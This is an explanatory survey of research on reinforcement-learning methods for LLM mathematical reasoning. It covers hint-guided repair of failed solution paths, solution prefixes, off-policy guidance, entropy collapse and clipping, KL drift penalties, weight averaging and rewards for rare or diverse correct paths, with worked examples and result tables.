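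But the trained model won't have this help, so a path written with the solution in view may be a poor example. On the cups problem, such a path might begin "The hint says that 4 cups have cracks". The verifier accepts it if it ends in 8, and fine-tuning on it teaches the model to cite hints that don't exist. Other paths never mention the solution but still depend on it. The model might choose an unusual substitution on line two because it can see from the solution that the substitution is useful on line twenty. Without the solution, it would almost never take that step.

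### Self-Steered Reasoner

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Tell*, use the reference solution only to choose among steps the model might have taken anyway. Their method, Self-Steered Reasoner, repairs a failed path in four steps:

1. The model summarizes the failed path, compares it with the reference solution and writes a hint that explains the mistake and how to fix it. In a second pass, the model removes details that would give the answer away, and the software discards any hint that still contains the final answer.
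2. The software computes the model's next-token probabilities along the failed path, with and without the hint. It finds the ten positions where they differ most, picks one at random and deletes the rest of the path from there.
3. The model writes a new ending with the hint in its prompt, using only tokens that it would give a probability above 0.02 without the hint.
4. The verifier checks the result. A correct path goes into the training set, and a wrong one goes back to step 1.

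To measure the difference in step 2, the software uses KL divergence. If p(v) is the probability of token v without the hint and q(v) is its probability with the hint, the divergence is

Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)], summed over all tokens v

This is zero where the hint changes nothing and large where it favours tokens that the unaided model would rarely choose. In step 3, the software replaces q with

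r(v) = q(v) / Z if p(v) > 0.02, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total of q over the allowed tokens. If that total is zero, the software draws one token from p and then returns to the rule.

Suppose a failed attempt at the cups problem has reached "4 × 3 = 12 cups." Without a hint, the model starts the next sentence with "12" (leading to 12 − 1 = 11) with probability 0.90, with "Each" (leading to "Each box has a cracked cup") with probability 0.06, and with "The" (leading to "The hint says") with probability 0.01. With a hint, these probabilities become 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The rule removes "The" and rescales the others, so "12" gets 0.25 and "Each", the useful opening, gets 0.75, up from 0.06 without the hint. The model also can't start the sentence by citing the hint.

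The rule limits each token separately, so a whole path can still be extremely unlikely. Ten tokens in a row with a probability of 0.02 each have a combined probability of about 1 in 10^17. Some repaired paths may therefore be ones the unaided model would almost never write.

### How much the restriction costs

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary reinforcement learning until it stopped improving, then collected 197 problems that it failed in all 64 attempts. Their search started from 16 failed paths per problem and ran for up to four rounds, producing at most 64 new endings per problem. It found correct paths for 30.5% of the problems after one round and 74.6% (147 problems) after four. Making one correction to each of the 64 failed paths solved only 102 problems. Without hints, the model solved one problem in 128 attempts.

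To isolate the effect of the 0.02 rule, they ran the first round with and without it, using the same failed paths, hints and restart points:

| 16 new endings per problem | Unrestricted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once | 92.9% | 32.0% |
| Endings that were correct | 68.6% | 5.7% |
| Leak phrases per path | 25.44 | 0.02 |

Leak phrases are a list of twelve expressions, such as "the hint says" and "reference answer". The unrestricted model used them about 25 times per path, despite an instruction in its prompt not to discuss the hint.

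The evidence on hidden dependence is weaker. One measure, how much a path raises the model's probability of reciting the reference solution, fell from 10.9% to 4.3% under the restriction, but most restricted paths were wrong, and wrong paths naturally resemble the solution less. On the 60 problems that both versions solved, this measure fell only from 8.4% to 5.6%, and overlap in wording with the reference answer was about 85% for both versions.

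Lowering the threshold produces more correct paths but also more leaks. In a separate test with one attempt per problem, the model solved 6 problems at a threshold of 0.1, 31 at 0.02, and 119 at 0.001, but the paths at 0.001 contained about two leak phrases each.

The choice of restart point also affects how many problems are solved. In the first round, choosing it by KL divergence solved 60 problems, while choosing it at random solved 38. Using the hint but restarting from the beginning solved only 7, probably because the hint diagnoses one failed path and is little use without it.

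### Does training on the repaired paths help?

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 588 examples, four for each of the 147 solved problems, and then resumed reinforcement learning. They compared this with continued reinforcement learning and with five other ways to use the reference solutions. Answer-conditioned generation puts the solution in the prompt and keeps the correct paths. Hinted Decode and DAIL also try to match the model's own way of writing, while DASD selects tokens by the unaided model's confidence. OPSD trains the model online to match the token probabilities of a version that can see the solution.

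| Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy (%) | pass@8 (%) | Leak phrases per training path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued reinforcement learning | 61.9 | 78.9 | – |
| Answer-conditioned generation | 62.0 | 79.9 | 26.35 |
| Hinted Decode | 62.8 | 76.9 | 39.26 |
| DAIL | 57.1 | 77.8 | 31.46 |
| DASD | 52.1 | 76.0 | 22.44 |
| OPSD | 64.1 | 79.0 | – |
| Self-Steered Reasoner | 66.8 | 80.1 | 0.02 |

The scores are averages over AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026, three recent competition sets. Self-Steered Reasoner beat continued reinforcement learning by 4.9 points on Qwen3-8B and by 5.2 points on a 4-billion-parameter model. The scores are probably a little high for every method, because they come from whichever checkpoint did best on these same tests. DASD's result is weak evidence about the idea behind it, because its generated paths all fell into repetition.

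On Qwen3-8B, pass@8 rose by only 1.2 points, so most of the improvement came from solving problems more reliably. On the smaller model, pass@8 rose by 6.6 points. Neither score measures how many of the 147 repaired problems the trained model can solve unaided.

### Starting from part of a solution

Developers can also give hints during reinforcement learning, instead of collecting paths for fine-tuning. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) put the beginning of a human-written solution in the prompt and tell the model to continue from it. For each problem, they use the shortest prefix that leads the starting model to at least one correct answer. They then run GRPO on an equal mix of problems with and without prefixes. The updates apply only to the model's own continuation, so the model isn't trained to copy the human text.

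They tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with hard problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts:

| Scores in % | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 |
| Hard problems only | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| Hard problems with prefixes | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
| The same mix with prefixes | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 |
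| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 24.5 |

Ordinary GRPO made progress on these problems, so 128 failed attempts didn't mean the model couldn't learn to solve them. Prefixes helped most when the training set also contained many easy problems, which otherwise dominated the updates.

Qu and colleagues think practice with a prefix helps models solve problems without one because models often go back and rework the prefix's steps, and so also learn to continue from points they could reach alone. When the researchers told the model not to repeat or refer to the prefix, it solved more problems with the prefix but had a lower pass@32 without it, which supports this explanation.

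*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta et al., 2026) corrects for the mismatch by weighting each token by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. If a hint raises the success rate from p to q and the weights apply to whole paths, correct paths keep an average of p/q of their credit, and the penalty on wrong paths grows by a factor of (1 − p)/(1 − q). For a hint that raises success from 0.1% to 50%, correct paths keep only 0.2% of their credit and the penalty doubles. An exact correction therefore removes most of the hint's positive signal. The token-by-token weighting used in the paper only approximates this correction.

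The training set was 595 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in 64 attempts. Average pass@1 on other benchmarks was 27.8% with GRPO, 30.3% with a version of POPE and 31.7% with the correction. Two other prefix methods, PrefixRL and BREAD, scored 28.4% and 29.5%. In single runs on models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, PrefixRL and BREAD fell below GRPO, while the corrected method still beat it by 1.7 and 1.8 points. Smaller models may be worse at carrying over what they learn with a hint to attempts without one. But the correction didn't improve the smaller models' average pass@16.

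### Withdrawing the help

Solved examples of other problems can show the model a method without revealing the answer. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) puts two such examples in half of the prompts at the start of training and steadily reduces that share to zero. The method beat plain GRPO in all ten comparisons, across five kinds of puzzle and two 3-billion-parameter models, by 1.3 to 22.3 points. The largest gain was on sorting words, where Qwen2.5-3B's score rose from 53.3% to 75.7%.

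They also tested a 7-billion-parameter model on Q, a terse programming language used in finance. With plain GRPO, the model mostly learned to write valid code and solved only 5.0% of the problems. With examples, it solved 26.3%, although slightly less of its code was valid.

The choice of examples and the schedule for including them in prompts both affect results. With RLOO, a policy-gradient method related to GRPO, examples raised word sorting from 20.3% to 67.3% but lowered matrix manipulation from 8.7% to 1.7%. On a pattern-completion puzzle, accuracy was 26% with no examples, 31% when half of the early prompts included them, and 23% when all of them did.

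A fixed schedule can also withdraw help too early or too late. *Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the help to the model's progress. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, the model reads the reference solution, writes four hints and makes eight new attempts with each. These attempts get less weight in training as more problems produce both right and wrong answers without hints. Qwen3-8B averaged 53.8% on nine mathematics benchmarks with this method, compared with 47.6% for GRPO without hints. When the weight on hinted attempts was fixed, it averaged 45.0%, which was worse than using no hints.

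### Mixing in a stronger model's paths

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, a method that adds a complete solution to each GRPO group. The model writes seven rollouts, and DeepSeek-R1 supplies an eighth that is known to be correct. If the model's seven attempts all fail, the group still contains one success for it to learn from.

The model tends to learn the outside tokens to which it already assigns a high probability and ignore the unlikely ones, because the basic update weights each outside token by its current probability p. LUFFY changes this weight to 0.1p / (p + 0.1)², which raises it to 0.083 when p = 0.01 and lowers it to 0.09 when p = 0.9.

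Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.1% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with LUFFY, compared with 45.5% with reinforcement learning alone and 48.2% with fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions followed by reinforcement learning. LUFFY also improved Llama 3.1 8B on a hard training set where ordinary reinforcement learning earned no reward.

However, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that software bugs had weakened the fine-tuning baseline. The more serious bug made the optimizer ignore part of each batch. With the bugs fixed, fine-tuning alone scored 52.2%, and adding reinforcement learning raised that to 57.0%. LUFFY scored 46.3% in their single run, and the best published result among similar methods was 53.2%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two stages together reached 43.7%, compared with 14.4% for LUFFY. They didn't test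 whether mixing helps after proper fine-tuning, and it might, but there is now little reason to prefer LUFFY to training in two stages.

Fine-tuning worked well here but badly in the POPE experiments, probably because the solutions were different. DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning that another model can imitate, while human solutions often leave out steps a model needs. The dataset here was also far larger, with about 46,000 problems.

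### Which methods are still self-improvement?

Ordinary RLVR needs an external answer key. STaR's rationalization needs nothing more, so it is self-improvement in the same sense as RLVR. Self-Steered Reasoner and *Teach to Learn* also need worked solutions. They can reasonably be called self-improvement because the model writes both the hints and the paths it trains on, but some of the ideas come from whoever wrote the solutions. POPE and Off-Context GRPO are a little further from self-improvement, since the model continues from someone else's text.

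The puzzle experiments with solved examples are a borderline case between self-training and distillation. The model trained on reasoning it wrote itself, but GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, wrote the reasoning in the 20 examples for each puzzle. LUFFY is partly distillation, because the model trains directly on DeepSeek-R1's text. The two-stage method that outperformed it starts with distillation and then switches to the model's own attempts.

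A teacher's hints can raise scores much more than a model's own hints. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that training with the model's own hints raised pass@1,024 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 63.6% to 69.7%, while training with a teacher's hints raised it to 95.2%. If the test used GPQA's usual four answer options, some of that gain could come from more varied guessing.

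Methods that rely on worked solutions can't produce reasoning paths for problems nobody has solved. On those, the model has to find a correct path itself, using what it has learned from other problems.

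## Keeping sampling random and the model close to its start

Without a hint, a model can learn only from the correct reasoning paths it samples. Developers can help rare paths continue to appear by keeping the sampling random or by limiting how far training moves the model from its starting point. Both approaches act only on probabilities, so they don't distinguish paths that use different methods from paths that differ only in wording.

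### Entropy and accuracy during training

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. They used no drift penalty and nothing else that would hold entropy up. In runs of 2,400 steps, the first 200 steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. By step 800, both figures had passed 90%. Accuracy followed a simple curve:

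R = −a·e^H + b

R is accuracy on validation problems, H is the average entropy per token (using natural logarithms), and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. With a = 20 and b = 70, for example, accuracy is 16% at H = 1 and 48% at H = 0.1. At zero entropy, accuracy is b − a = 50%, so a model at H = 0.1 can gain two more percentage points.

When fitted to the first 36 steps of training on Qwen2.5 models, the curve predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one point. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm didn't change the curve.

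This doesn't show that lost entropy causes the plateau. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and slowly later, so a two-parameter curve could fit the relationship between them even if something else drove both. The ceiling also applies only to single attempts in runs without entropy control. Cui and colleagues say the law may not be universal, because other groups saw different patterns with other starting models or outside training data.

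### Which updates lower entropy

Raising the probability of a token can raise or lower entropy. At the start of the cups problem, "4" has probability 0.8 and "3" has 0.2, so the entropy is 0.72 bits. An update that adds 0.5 to the raw score of "4" lowers entropy to 0.56 bits, while one that adds 0.5 to the score of "3" raises it to 0.87 bits.

Cui and colleagues derive the general rule for one policy-gradient step, assuming that every token in every context has its own raw score:

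change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(log p, p·A)

Here η is the learning rate, p is a token's probability and A is its advantage. When likely tokens tend to have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Penalizing a rare token also lowers entropy. Throughout the training of Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive and closely tracked the fall in entropy. It was higher on easy problems, where the model's usual answer is mostly right.

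Their two fixes restrain the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov leaves a small random share of the high-covariance tokens out of the update. KL-Cov keeps every token in the update but penalizes any change in the model's probabilities at the tokens with the highest covariance. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists KL-Cov settings that apply the penalty to only 0.02% of tokens.

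### A higher limit for rare tokens

GRPO's clipping also holds back rare tokens. *DAPO* (2025) gives an example with the usual limit of ε = 0.2. A rewarded token with probability 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012, but one at 0.9 can rise to 0.999 because its limit is 1.08, above any possible probability. In practice, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

DAPO's "Clip-Higher" rule raises the upper limit to 0.28 but keeps the lower one at 0.2, because loosening the lower limit would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 in one batch. If every batch raised it as far as the limit allows, it would reach 0.1 after 10 batches, compared with 13 under the old limit.

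*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the effect of clipping by using random rewards, which give the model nothing to learn. It proves that, under certain conditions, the upper clipping limit still lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. On real mathematics problems, tuning the two limits prevented entropy from collapsing and improved pass@k.

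Clip-Higher alone raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 only from 36% to 38%, while all of DAPO's changes together raised it from 30% to 50%. Clip-Higher also doesn't reliably protect coverage. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues described earlier, training with DAPO left pass@256 on Minerva well below the starting model's.

verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to the covariance methods in an open training library, compares the three remedies on seven mathematics benchmarks:

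| Average score (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The order of Clip-Cov and KL-Cov on the 7B model is uncertain, because the published averages are not simple means of the seven scores, and simple means would put Clip-Cov slightly ahead. Both still beat Clip-Higher. After GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times higher.

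*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a later comparison, found no method that was consistently best. Among the 7B models, DAPO had the best single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500, at 77.2%, but KL-Cov had the higher pass@64, at 94.0% against DAPO's 92.6%, a difference of seven problems. Clip-Cov did best on average at 3B, but in its 7B run accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as the model's answers ran to the length limit. By then, nearly every attempt failed, so most updates had no reward differences to use, which left Clip-Cov with nothing to correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report, also concludes that Clip-Cov slows collapses but can't prevent all of them.

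Too much entropy can also hurt training. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that methods against collapse can cause an "entropy explosion", in which randomness obscures the learning signal. In the paper's experiments, Clip-Higher prevented collapse, but performance still stalled later. Newer methods therefore control both increases and decreases in entropy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the clipping limits during training, and *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) discards selected rollouts so that entropy follows a curve chosen in advance. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports the best performance at an intermediate level of entropy.

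### When more entropy helps and when it hurts

An entropy bonus adds η times the policy's entropy to the reward, and an entropy penalty subtracts it. Researchers have reported gains from both. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes this conflict and finds no simple causal link between entropy and performance in earlier work.

An entropy bonus can lower accuracy because it also rewards the model for writing varied wrong paths. If a correct path has a reward of 1 and a wrong one has a reward of 0, the policy that maximizes reward plus bonus gives each path a probability proportional to exp(r/η), where r is the path's reward and η is the bonus's weight. The bonus does much less harm when a problem has many correct paths. For example, with η = 0.2, each correct path is e^5 ≈ 148 times as likely as each wrong one. If there are 1,000 wrong paths, this policy is right 13% of the time with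 one correct path and 70% of the time with 16.

Gai and colleagues found this pattern in real training. A bonus improved on plain GRPO in the number game Countdown, and a penalty did worse. On MATH-500, the penalty helped and the bonus hurt. They then counted the different correct solutions per problem in four tasks, using 200 problems from each:

| | Knights and Knaves | Math | Countdown-3 | Countdown |
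|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions per problem | 1.5 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 15.7 |
| Effect of bonus on pass@8 | −9.0% | −6.0% | +1.0% | +3.4% |

The order is as expected, but the evidence covers only four tasks, two of which are versions of the same game. Still, the bonus lowered pass@8 on two tasks, even though pass@8 is supposed to benefit from variety.

A language model's large vocabulary makes the problem worse. Entropy bonuses have long worked well in games, where a player might choose among hundreds of actions. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) points out that a language model chooses among a hundred thousand or more tokens at each step, so the usual bonus biases it much more strongly. Most of those tokens make no sense in context, but the model can get the bonus by giving each of them a little probability. Cui and colleagues also found simple entropy bonuses ineffective.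 A bonus that applies only to correct paths does not reward varied mistakes.

### Different wording, same method

Even among correct paths, entropy mostly doesn't measure variety of method. The entropy of a path is the entropy of the choice of method plus the average entropy of the wording given the method. A model that always counts all the cups, but picks evenly among 16 phrasings, has 4 bits of entropy. A model that picks evenly between two methods, counting all the cups and counting per box, with one phrasing for each, has only 1 bit.

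Averaging entropy over tokens makes the choice of method even harder to detect. If a single token determines the method in a 200-token reasoning path, switching from always using one method to choosing evenly between two adds 1 bit of entropy in total, or 0.005 bits per token. Slightly more varied phrasing could raise the average by the same amount.

This helps explain why entropy is a poor guide to results. GTPO, a method in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7B model still scored 71.0% on MATH-500. It also explains why a higher sampling temperature does so little. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature to match the starting model's entropy, but this didn't close the gap at large k. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that a higher temperature during training delays entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it. If a model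 gives the per-box method almost no probability, a modest increase in temperature will mostly produce new phrasings of the method it already uses most.

### Adjusting the temperature each round

A fixed temperature can also be wrong for part of a run. Besides monitoring how variety fell over successive rounds, Zeng and colleagues built a loop that changes its own sampling settings. For each problem, it calculates a balance score:

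balance = min(n′/n*, 1) × n′/n

Here n is the number of responses that pass the filter, n′ is the number of those that are correct and different from each other, and n* is the number the developers want per problem. The first factor rewards enough good responses, and the second rewards few bad ones. With n* = 8, keeping two responses, both correct, scores 0.25. Keeping 64 responses with 16 correct also scores 0.25, while keeping 10 with 8 correct scores 0.8.

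At the start of each round, the software tests combinations of temperature and reward threshold on 600 training problems. It then uses the combination with the highest average score to sample and filter responses for the full training set. On mathematics, it chose a temperature of 0.5 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and mostly 1.1 from the fifth round on. This fits the earlier results, where higher temperatures hurt STaR's weak model but worked for RFT's stronger ones. A stronger model also needs more randomness to avoid repeating itself.

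| Scores in % | One attempt | At least one correct in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, online training | 23.2 | 62.6 |
| MATH, B-STaR | 27.8 | 67.2 |
| GSM8K, online training | 46.8 | 91.4 |
| GSM8K, B-STaR | 53.8 | 93.6 |
| APPS, online training | 17.3 | 45.8 |
| APPS, B-STaR | 19.6 | 49.3 |

B-STaR is one of the few remedies that improved both scores on all three benchmarks. The mathematics results are for Mistral 7B with the step-level reward model, and the programming results are for Llama 3 8B. On the stronger Llama 3.1 8B, its lead over the next-best method on MATH shrank to about one point.

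The source of the gain is less clear. Adjusting only the temperature raised MATH accuracy to 25.0%, and adjusting the threshold as well raised it to 27.8%. But the threshold only moved from 0 to −0.1 after the first round and then stayed there, so some of that difference may be noise. The balance score also counts differently worded solutions as different, so a high score doesn't mean the model is using several methods.

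### Matching exploration to the model

The right amount of randomness may depend on how varied the model's outputs already are. *Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) compares making many independent attempts (breadth) with working repeatedly on a few promising ones (depth).

They derive when depth, or repeated attempts with one approach, is better than independent attempts. Suppose a model is right on 10% of independent attempts and 30% of attempts that use its best approach, and that the attempts it uses to find this approach solve nothing. Depth is then more likely to produce a correct answer only if the search takes less than about 70% of the attempts. With 64 attempts, an approach that comes up 20% of the time takes 14 attempts to find with 95% confidence, so depth is better. An approach that comes up 5% of the time takes 59, so independent attempts are better.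 The calculation assumes that the model can recognize its best approach when it finds it.

To test this, researchers gave eight models 16 attempts at each of 1,024 very hard problems from DeepMath. The two depth methods started from six varied openings. One then branched off from failed attempts at tokens where the model was uncertain, and the other had the model criticize a failed attempt and try again.

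| pass@16 (%) | Independent attempts | Branching | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, pre-trained | 90.0 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, instruction-tuned | 91.2 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, RLVR | 68.9 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| OLMo-3 7B, pre-trained | 85.1 | 90.7 | 88.3 |
| OLMo-3 7B, instruction-tuned | 68.0 | 81.5 | 80.9 |
| OLMo-3 7B, RLVR | 72.0 | 83.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron-3 30B, pre-trained | 92.8 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
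| Nemotron-3 30B, post-trained | 49.9 | 64.4 | 69.4 |

Depth helped every model that had been trained further, though it helped the instruction-tuned Qwen only slightly. It badly hurt two of the three pre-trained models. Choraria and colleagues attribute this to diversity, since pre-trained models gave the most varied responses in every family. OLMo is an exception, because depth improved its pre-trained version too. Length limits also complicate the comparison, because the post-trained Nemotron model often ran out of tokens, which explains its low baseline and much of its improvement.

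The same experiments show that diversity is not always useful. In the pre-trained models, wrong responses varied more than correct ones, so much of the models' diversity was among wrong responses.

There is little evidence on training. A pre-trained 1.7B model reached 16% accuracy after reinforcement learning on rollouts collected with branching, compared with 27% with ordinary sampling. The post-trained version reached 59% with branching and 61% without it, a difference of two or three problems out of 128. Branching helped neither model, but its settings came from the earlier test, and tuning them might have improved the results.

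### Penalizing drift

GRPO's drift penalty is usually a KL divergence. If p(y) is the current probability of a path and p₀(y) its probability under the starting model, the penalty is proportional to

Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)]

This does surprisingly little to protect rare paths. Each term is weighted by the path's current probability, so once a path has nearly disappeared, its term is close to zero. Swapping p and p₀ gives a divergence that does punish the loss of old paths:

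Σ p₀(y) log [p₀(y) / p(y)]

Take the cups problem, where the starting model gives 50% to counting all the cups, 10% to counting per box and 40% to the wrong path. Suppose training lowers the wrong path to 5%, and the common solution takes whatever the per-box solution loses:

| Probability of counting per box | Usual KL penalty | Swapped version |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.97 |
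| 0.0001% | 0.51 | 1.66 |

The usual penalty hardly changes as the per-box solution goes from rare to almost never appearing, while the swapped version keeps growing. However, the swapped version also penalizes the removal of wrong paths. In the second row, the wrong path's drop from 40% to 5% adds 0.83 to the total. Applying the swapped version only to correct paths would solve this, but the developer would first have to collect those paths.

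Many developers have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* leaves it out because a model has to move far from its start to learn long reasoning, and *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* says its effect on reasoning tasks is often negligible or counterproductive. Weakening the penalty also made no clear difference to coverage at k = 4,096 in Yang's GRPO runs. But when Zhou applied it only to problems at risk, both pass@1 and pass@256 were higher than with plain GRPO.

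*Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the swapped divergence for the opposite purpose. Its method, ED-GRPO, keeps the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. It also rewards the model for moving away from the version that generated the latest rollouts, so that it doesn't settle on the reasoning paths that version samples most often.

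On the first update after sampling, this reward has the same effect as subtracting a small constant from every rollout's advantage. The constant would cancel out with unlimited samples, but with only a handful of rollouts it lowers the probability of each sampled rollout, correct or not, and raises the probability of all other outputs. This resembles giving extra weight to incorrect rollouts, which preserved variety in experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

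Across four combinations of model and dataset, ED-GRPO beat GRPO by an average of 2.6 points with one greedy attempt and by 1.3 points with a majority vote over ten. The larger gain on single attempts is odd for a method meant to increase variety. Majority voting is a weak test of coverage, because a rare correct answer almost never wins the vote.

### Averaging early and late weights

WiSE-FT, a technique originally from image classification, leaves training alone and combines two saved versions of the model afterwards. It sets each parameter to

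w = (1 − λ) w_early + λ w_late

where λ is between 0 and 1. If the raw scores changed in proportion to the parameters, λ = 0.5 would give each path a probability proportional to the geometric mean of its two earlier probabilities. Suppose the late model gives the two correct cup solutions 94.9% and 0.1%. Averaging it with the starting model gives 82% and 1.2%. Accuracy drops from 95% to 83%, but the chance of seeing the per-box solution in 64 attempts rises from 6% to just over half.

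Real networks can do better than this calculation suggests. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of early and late checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning. This recovered nearly all of the lost pass@k and raised pass@1, perhaps because averaging cancels some of the late model's overfitting. Averaging takes almost no compute if the developer has kept an early checkpoint. But the gains may not carry over from fine-tuning to long reinforcement learning runs, and averaging can only bring back solutions that one of the two models could already write.

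## Rewarding rare and varied correct paths

The ordinary reward is the same for every correct path. Developers can change this by giving larger rewards for correct paths to which the model assigns low probability, by rewarding differences between paths, or by scoring several attempts together.

### Paying more for unlikely paths

The unlikeliness reward, proposed by He, Fried and Welleck in 2025, ranks the rollouts in a group by the probability the model assigned them and reduces the reward of the more probable correct ones. Because only the ranking matters, the rarest rollout gets the same relative boost whether it is twice or a thousand times as rare as the others.

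Differential smoothing, from Gai and colleagues, uses the probability itself. It computes GRPO's advantage A as usual and then, for correct paths only, changes it to

A − γ log p(y)

where p(y) is the path's probability and γ sets the strength. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so subtracting it adds a bonus, and the bonus is larger for rarer paths.

Suppose a group of four attempts at the cups problem contains two that count all the cups, one that counts per box and one wrong path. With γ = 0.2, the advantages are:

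| Rollout | Probability | GRPO | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts all the cups | 0.5 | +0.58 | +0.72 |
| Counts all the cups | 0.5 | +0.58 | +0.72 |
| Counts per box | 0.1 | +0.58 | +1.04 |
| Wrong | 0.4 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

After one gradient step of size 1 on the raw scores, averaged over the group, plain GRPO moves the probabilities of the two correct solutions to 64.0% and 11.1%, which increases their ratio from 5 to 5.8. With smoothing, the probabilities move to 63.9% and 12.5%, a ratio of 5.1. If γ is above about 0.24, the ratio falls below 5.

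By chance, a path with 10% probability makes up a quarter of this group. In a large group where each path's share equals its probability, γ would have to be about 2.9 to stop the ratio from growing.

Gai and colleagues' own theory is more optimistic because it solves for the final policy under a drift penalty of strength β. Adding the bonus to the reward gives

p_new(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 − γ/β) exp(r(y)/β)

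so a ratio of 5 to 1 between two correct paths becomes 5^(1 − γ/β). With γ at half of β, it falls to 2.2. They also prove that for any bonus on the entropy of all paths, some setting of differential smoothing does at least as well on both accuracy and variety. Both results assume that training knows the reward of every path, which leaves out the sampling losses that cause much of the problem.

The full method, DS-GRPO, also adds γ′ log p(y) to the advantages of wrong paths, which penalizes rare mistakes more than common ones. Gai and colleagues argue that this penalty raises accuracy without affecting variety among correct paths, and the full method beat changing only the correct paths or only the wrong ones at every k. But the penalty also concentrates the remaining errors on the most common mistake, which could worsen results on problems like those where Yang found trained models stuck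 on one wrong answer.

As written, the formula also rewards length. If tokens typically have a probability of 0.9, a correct path of 200 tokens has a log-probability of −21. At γ = 0.03, the value used for the number game Countdown, that path gets a bonus of 0.63. A correct path of 1,000 tokens with the same typical probability gets 3.2, more than the +2.65 that GRPO gives the only correct path in a group of eight.

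In mathematics tests on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, DS-GRPO beat GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points at pass@1 and by 0.5 to 6.7 points at pass@64. Gai and colleagues also compared both with the starting model at much larger k:

| Lead over the starting model (points) | k = 1 | 64 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 3,072 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +9.5 | +8.8 | +5.1 | +0.7 | −1.4 | −3.8 |
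| DS-GRPO | +12.7 | +8.3 | +6.8 | +4.0 | +2.7 | +1.6 |

GRPO falls behind somewhere between 2,048 and 3,072 attempts, while DS-GRPO stays ahead throughout. A method that protects rare solutions should do this, but the figures lack the uncertainty bands that Yang's test requires. DS-GRPO improves on plain GRPO only at the two ends of the range; from 16 to 128 attempts, plain GRPO was level or slightly ahead.

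DS-GRPO also beat the unlikeliness reward at every k on Countdown and MATH-500. Gai and colleagues, who developed DS-GRPO, tried several settings of the unlikeliness reward, but their comparison may still favor their own method.

### Paying for difference

A path can be improbable because it uses an unusual method or just because it uses unusual words. Other methods therefore compare the paths in a group with each other.

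*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVER, which offers two measures of a path's diversity. Textual diversity is 1 minus the path's average BLEU score against the other paths, where BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Equational diversity is the share of the path's formulas that appear in no other path in the group. If two paths write 4 × 3 = 12 and 12 − 4 = 8, and a third writes 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 × 2 = 8, the first two score 0 and the third scores 1. Unless the software recognizes equivalent formulas, a path that writes 3 × 4 = 12 instead of 4 × 3 = 12 would also get credit for a new formula.

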